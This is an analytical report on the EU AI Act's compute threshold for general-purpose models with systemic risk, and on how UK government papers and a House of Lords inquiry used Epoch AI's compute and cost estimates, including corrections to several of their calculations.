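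These counts don't measure how many models the law covers. Some exclusions would make the legal count lower. The Act doesn't apply to a model that a Chinese company trains and releases only in China, and Kumar and Manning were unsure whether image and video generators would qualify as general-purpose, or whether the duties would reach models already on the market in August 2025. Other differences would make the legal count higher. The forecasts leave out models that aren't notable, and more of those will be above 10^25 as that figure falls behind the frontier. Epoch also counts a base model and all its later versions as one model.

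### Is compute a sensible proxy for risk?

Even with exact compute counts, a regulator could monitor the wrong models. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that compute thresholds oversimplify the problem and may do little to reduce risks. As Erben and colleagues summarise the argument, smaller models often outperform larger ones, better data and training techniques can matter more than compute, and a fixed threshold soon goes out of date. Hooker also objected that neither 10^25 nor 10^26 has a clear scientific justification.

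The usual reply comes from Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whose 2024 paper defends thresholds as an initial filter. As Kumar and Manning summarise it, compute identifies models that deserve a closer look and is easier to quantify than the other inputs to building a model. Heim also co-wrote the JRC study, which answers Hooker similarly. If a small model turns out to be dangerous, the Commission can designate it under Article 51(1)(b). In response to the charge that the threshold is arbitrary, Heim and his co-authors on the study say that targeting the top 10 to 20 models gives it a rationale. But that target depends largely on how many models a regulator has the staff to assess. This is a sensible administrative reason for a threshold, but it leaves Hooker's question about risk open. Heim and his co-authors also say that the relationship between capability and systemic risk is poorly understood.

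Epoch cites estimates that improvements in training efficiency reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 each year. At those rates, a developer in late 2025 could match a late-2023 model trained with 10^25 FLOP while staying well below the EU threshold. It would need about 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP at the slower rate and 3.6 × 10^23 at the faster rate.

Whether that counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the rule. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a model that only matches the best models of 2023 no longer has them. On that reading, the threshold should rise. But if a model could help someone build a weapon in 2023, an equally capable model can still help after better ones appear. Erben and colleagues reply that society adapts and other AI systems may help with defence. That is plausible for some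 risks, such as software flaws that people can fix, but they don't show that it is true in general.

Reasoning models are a harder case for the threshold. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20% of DeepSeek-R1's training compute went on the later stage that taught it to reason, and they describe the resulting improvement as disproportionately large. They also report an experiment in which further training raised a small model's score on school mathematics problems from 45% to 68%, using about 2% more compute. Users can improve results again by letting a finished model compute for longer, which doesn't count towards training compute.

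According to the JRC study, compute thresholds would become useless if developers kept reusing old base models and improving them with additional training that used little compute. The study finds no sign of this and cites Epoch's chart of rising training compute. The chart shows that developers were still using more compute for large runs, but it can't show how much of the improvement in models came from that compute. Elsewhere, the study says that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened.

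The filter argument justifies some compute rules well, but Article 51 only partly. In a pure filter, crossing the threshold would trigger an examination, which would decide whether stricter duties applied. Under the AI Act, the duties apply once a model crosses the threshold, unless the developer persuades the Commission otherwise. One of those duties is to evaluate the model, which narrows the difference. But the developer of a large, harmless model still has to make its case, and the duties don't reach a small, dangerous model until the Commission identifies it.

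The alternatives to a compute threshold also have problems. Benchmarks measure capability more directly, but nobody can run them before a model is trained, and developers can make a model underperform on purpose. A cost threshold would mostly measure compute again, and it would have the same accounting problems as California's SB 1047. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, half the rental figure used earlier.

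### The Commission's guidelines and the threshold today

In July 2025, shortly before the duties took effect on 2 August, the Commission published guidelines on general-purpose models, with input from the JRC's experts. Guidelines can interpret the Act but can't change the number in Article 51, so the systemic-risk threshold stayed at 10^25.

The guidelines give compute an important role at a lower level, using 10^23 FLOP as an indicative test of whether a model that generates text, images or video is general-purpose. Outsiders would have trouble counting those models because Epoch's data has gaps at that level.

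The guidelines also cover modified models. In May 2025, before the final version came out, Epoch noted that the EU's approach was to treat a modified model as new if the changes used more than a third of the original training compute. If later training made up 20% of DeepSeek-R1's total compute, it used a quarter as much as training the base model did, so R1 wouldn't count as new. Epoch also counts R1 and its base model as one model. If the later training grew to half the original amount, the EU would count two models, while Epoch would still count one.

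Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported for the news service MLex that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. The JRC study also called for a higher threshold, but because of concerns about regulators' capacity. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025. It could change the threshold by a delegated act, which lets it amend details of a law without reopening the whole text.

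The Commission was slow to use its power to update the compute threshold. A review of the threshold was among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relied on MLex's account of an internal note. But in April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The EU amended the AI Act in May 2026, mainly to delay rules for high-risk systems, and the National Law Review reports that the duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule.

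The threshold therefore appears to have still been 10^25 when the Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Three weeks later, the office sent model developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was that between 45 and 77 models would be above the threshold by then, compared with four when the negotiators agreed on it.

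## How did the UK government and Parliament use the estimates?

UK officials and members of the House of Lords used Epoch's estimates to describe how fast AI was advancing, what training might soon cost and how much computing the country would need. Nobody needed the estimates to work out which models a law covered, because the UK set no compute threshold between 2023 and 2025. An error in them therefore couldn't change a company's legal obligations, though it could distort a forecast.

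### The discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit

*Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of the most advanced general-purpose models, makes the fullest use of Epoch's work. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published it on 25 October 2023, a week before the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit and five days before Biden signed his executive order. According to a note at the front, the paper is not government policy and does not represent the views of the experts who commented on it. Those experts included Sara Hooker, who criticised compute thresholds the following year.

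The paper's case that AI would keep improving relies on three charts. The first, from a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues, shows models making fewer errors as training compute rises. The second, from Epoch, shows the training compute of OpenAI's GPT models growing exponentially from 2018 to 2023. The third, from a 2023 paper by David Owen, whom Epoch hired that year, shows that models with more training compute score higher on broad benchmarks. Owen's chart matters most to the argument because it connects compute to useful abilities, but it shows only average scores. The officials acknowledged that nobody could reliably predict which specific abilities a larger model would gain.

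Another Epoch chart lists eight AI achievements between April 2022 and August 2023, including a passing score on the US medical licensing exam. It illustrates progress fairly, but it can't show how fast the field is moving because it leaves out the tasks that AI systems still failed.

The paper draws on several studies by Epoch's researchers for the trends behind this progress. Spending on training compute had roughly tripled each year, while the price of computing had fallen by about 30% a year. Better algorithms had halved the compute needed for a given result each year, and training datasets had grown by more than 50% a year. Published studies covered algorithmic progress in image recognition, but for language models, the paper's main subject, the officials cited an Epoch analysis that had not yet been published.

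They also cited forthcoming work by Tom Davidson, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Pablo Villalobos on improving a finished model, for example by giving it tools or better prompts. According to Epoch AI's later summary, several of these techniques help as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in training compute and cost less than a tenth as much as the original training. The officials concluded that many people could cheaply improve an advanced model once they had access to it. That is also an argument against judging a model by its training compute alone, although the paper doesn't discuss thresholds.

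### Fifty-five million

The paper states that training compute had grown 55 million-fold in a decade. That is 5.9-fold a year, faster than the four- to fivefold growth researchers have found for leading models since 2010. It is also faster than the paper's own trends imply. If spending triples and the price of computing falls by 30% each year, compute grows about 4.3-fold a year, or 2 million-fold in a decade.

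Someone most likely compared two individual models instead of two points on a trend line. If the later model was GPT-4, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the earlier one used about 3.8 × 10^17 FLOP, which a single H100 chip could now perform in about 16 minutes. Such a comparison can be accurate and still exaggerate the trend, because the result depends heavily on which small early model is used as the starting point. The footnote cites two works by Epoch's researchers but doesn't show the calculation.

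### From $50 million to $150 billion

Another footnote projects the cost of training. The officials started with a reported $50 million for the computing used to train GPT-4, assumed that spending would triple every year for seven years, and gave the result as $150 billion. The correct answer is lower:

$50 million × 3^7 = $50 million × 2,187 ≈ $109 billion

The published figure is 37% too high. The officials may have used an unrounded growth rate, since 3.14-fold growth a year would give $150 billion.

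Elsewhere, the paper reports Sam Altman's statement that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. Both figures could be right, since they may cover different costs. But using $100 million as the starting point gives a final forecast of $219 billion.

An error in a forecast's growth rate compounds each year, whereas doubling the starting cost only doubles the result, however long the forecast. In an evidence annex to a later strategy, DSIT (2025) cited Epoch's estimate that training costs had grown 2.6-fold a year since 2016. That rate is 13% lower than a tripling each year, but over seven years it gives a final cost 63% lower.

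| Starting cost of GPT-4 | After seven years at 2.6-fold a year | After seven years at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million (Cottier and colleagues) | $32 billion | $87 billion |
| $50 million (discussion paper) | $40 billion | $109 billion |
| $100 million (Altman's minimum) | $80 billion | $219 billion |

The highest result is almost seven times the lowest, although every input comes from a published source. Forecasts of when costs will reach a given level vary much less. Starting from $50 million, a training run would cost $100 billion after 6.9 years at the faster rate and after 8 years at the slower one.

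The officials used the projection to argue that developers would struggle to keep increasing compute at the same pace after 2030, because one training run would cost "hundreds of billions of pounds". Their footnote doesn't quite support that wording, since even $150 billion was only about £120 billion at the time. But one more year of tripling would raise the cost to that level, and the broader point holds with either total, because few companies could spend even $109 billion on a single training run.

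### The House of Lords inquiry

Epoch also submitted written evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry into large language models. The committee's report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), cites this evidence for two forecasts in its chapter on future trends.

One forecast is that the cost of developing a state-of-the-art model could reach $600 million to $3 billion within three years. This fits the discussion paper's assumptions, since $50 million tripling every year for three years comes to $1.35 billion, near the middle of the range in proportional terms. The committee added that further infrastructure costs could be substantial. The other forecast is that developers would use up the publicly available high-quality text, such as books, news and scientific articles, within three years and would then have to turn to poorer sources or new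 techniques.

The forecast of rising costs is relevant to the committee's request that the government make market competition an explicit aim of its AI policy, because higher costs favour rich companies. The forecast shortage of good text would make licensed material more valuable, and the peers called for investment in large, high-quality datasets to encourage developers to use licensed material. They heard from 41 expert witnesses and reviewed more than 900 pages of written evidence, and didn't base either recommendation on Epoch's numbers alone. They also recommended mandatory safety tests for "high-risk high-impact" models, which their summary doesn't define by training compute.

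The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee took the 55 million figure from the discussion paper and correctly described it as growth in the computing power used for training. However, a footnote says computing power is typically measured in operations per second, which is a speed, not a total. UK Parliament's *AI large language models have started a global discussion about the future* (2024), a web page promoting the committee's report, describes the figure as "the factor by which computing power has increased in the past decade" and doesn't mention training.

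That is a different claim, and it is false if readers take it to mean that computers became 55 million times faster. Epoch AI found in 2023 that the speed of the chips used for AI doubled about every 2.3 years, which is a roughly 20-fold increase in a decade. Most of the growth in training compute came from developers buying more chips and running them for longer.

### Advice to officials and the international report

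Epoch AI says it supported DSIT's work in 2023 through "consultations and collaborations" and gives the discussion paper as its example. It doesn't say what officials asked or what they did with the answers. Its review of 2023 also doesn't mention the AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in November 2023 and later renamed the AI Security Institute.

The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, an expert review that governments agreed to at the summit, provides a clearer connection. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, the institute provided its secretariat, and Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu helped write the interim version of May 2024. That version projected that, if trends continued, some models would by the end of 2026 use 40 to 100 times as much training compute as the largest models of 2023, or 3.4- to 4.6-fold growth a year, which is close to the trend in Epoch's data.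 The full report of January 2025 put the increase at about 100-fold by the end of 2026 and 10,000-fold by 2030. The 2030 figure matches Epoch's own forecast. The review carried more authority than an Epoch web page, but its compute projections weren't an independent check on Epoch's.

### The Compute Roadmap

The 10,000-fold figure appeared again in July 2025 in DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), the government's plan for building and sharing computing capacity. The roadmap includes a forecast that the most advanced AI will need 10,000 times as much computing by 2030, but it gives no source for the figure and never mentions Epoch. If the figure came from Epoch's forecast, the roadmap left out two important details. Epoch had concluded only that growth on this scale was possible, and had measured it from GPT-4. By July 2025, xAI had released a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, so reaching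 Epoch's forecast level of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would take a further increase of less than 2,000-fold.

The evidence annex cites Epoch repeatedly. It opens with a count from Epoch's database, which shows that developers released 165 models trained with more than 100,000 exaFLOP in 2024, compared with 30 in 2022. An exaFLOP is 10^18 operations, so this threshold is the familiar 10^23 FLOP. The annex calls these models "large-scale", although reaching the threshold costs only about $140,000 at the rental prices used earlier. The rise is probably real, but Epoch's coverage is incomplete at this level, so some of the increase could come from better record-keeping.

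The roadmap itself uses "exaFLOP" differently, as a speed of 10^18 operations per second. In it, the government promises to expand the AI Research Resource, its pool of public AI computing, from 21 to 420 exaFLOP by 2030. At 40% utilisation, the existing 21 exaFLOP could perform 10^23 operations in about three hours and twenty minutes. A reader who confused the two meanings would wrongly conclude that each of the 165 models needed nearly 5,000 times the country's entire public AI capacity.

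Some of the annex's other trends also need care. DSIT cites Epoch for chip performance improving by 31% a year and doubling every 2.2 years, but 31% annual growth means doubling every 2.6 years. The annex also gives the growth of training datasets as 3.7-fold a year, up from just over 1.5-fold in the discussion paper, without explaining the change. Both dataset figures come from Epoch's researchers and may describe different groups of models. For the growth of training compute, the subject Epoch is best known for, the annex relies on an OpenAI analysis of 2012 to 2018. It concludes that compute has been rising seven times faster than Moore's Law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. If compute grew four- to fivefold a year, it would be rising four to five times faster than Moore's Law.

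The annex also puts the cost of training GPT-4 in the UK at £9.5 billion. The analysts started with an assumed training cost of £32 million, using Epoch as one of their sources. This is about the same as the $40 million that Cottier and colleagues estimated. The analysts then added the cost of operating a one-gigawatt data centre for a year. However, the annex estimates that training GPT-4 took between 10 and 100 megawatts, at most a tenth of that data centre's capacity, and the training probably lasted just over three months. Nearly all of the £9.5 billion is therefore the cost of running a much larger facility for much longer than GPT-4's training required. The figure may help to compare electricity and other operating costs between countries, but it isn't a credible estimate of what GPT-4 would have cost to train in Britain.

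Epoch's data may have had a small part in a spending decision. DSIT commissioned McKinsey to forecast the UK's demand for computing, and Epoch is one of about ten sources for the public-sector forecast. The forecast is that public bodies could need an additional 420 exaFLOP per second by 2030, and DSIT presents it as the basis for expanding the AI Research Resource twentyfold, at a cost of more than £1 billion. However, the government had already adopted the twentyfold target in January 2025, when it accepted the recommendations of its AI Opportunities Action Plan. Because the forecast matches the target exactly, it looks more like support for that decision than the reason for it.
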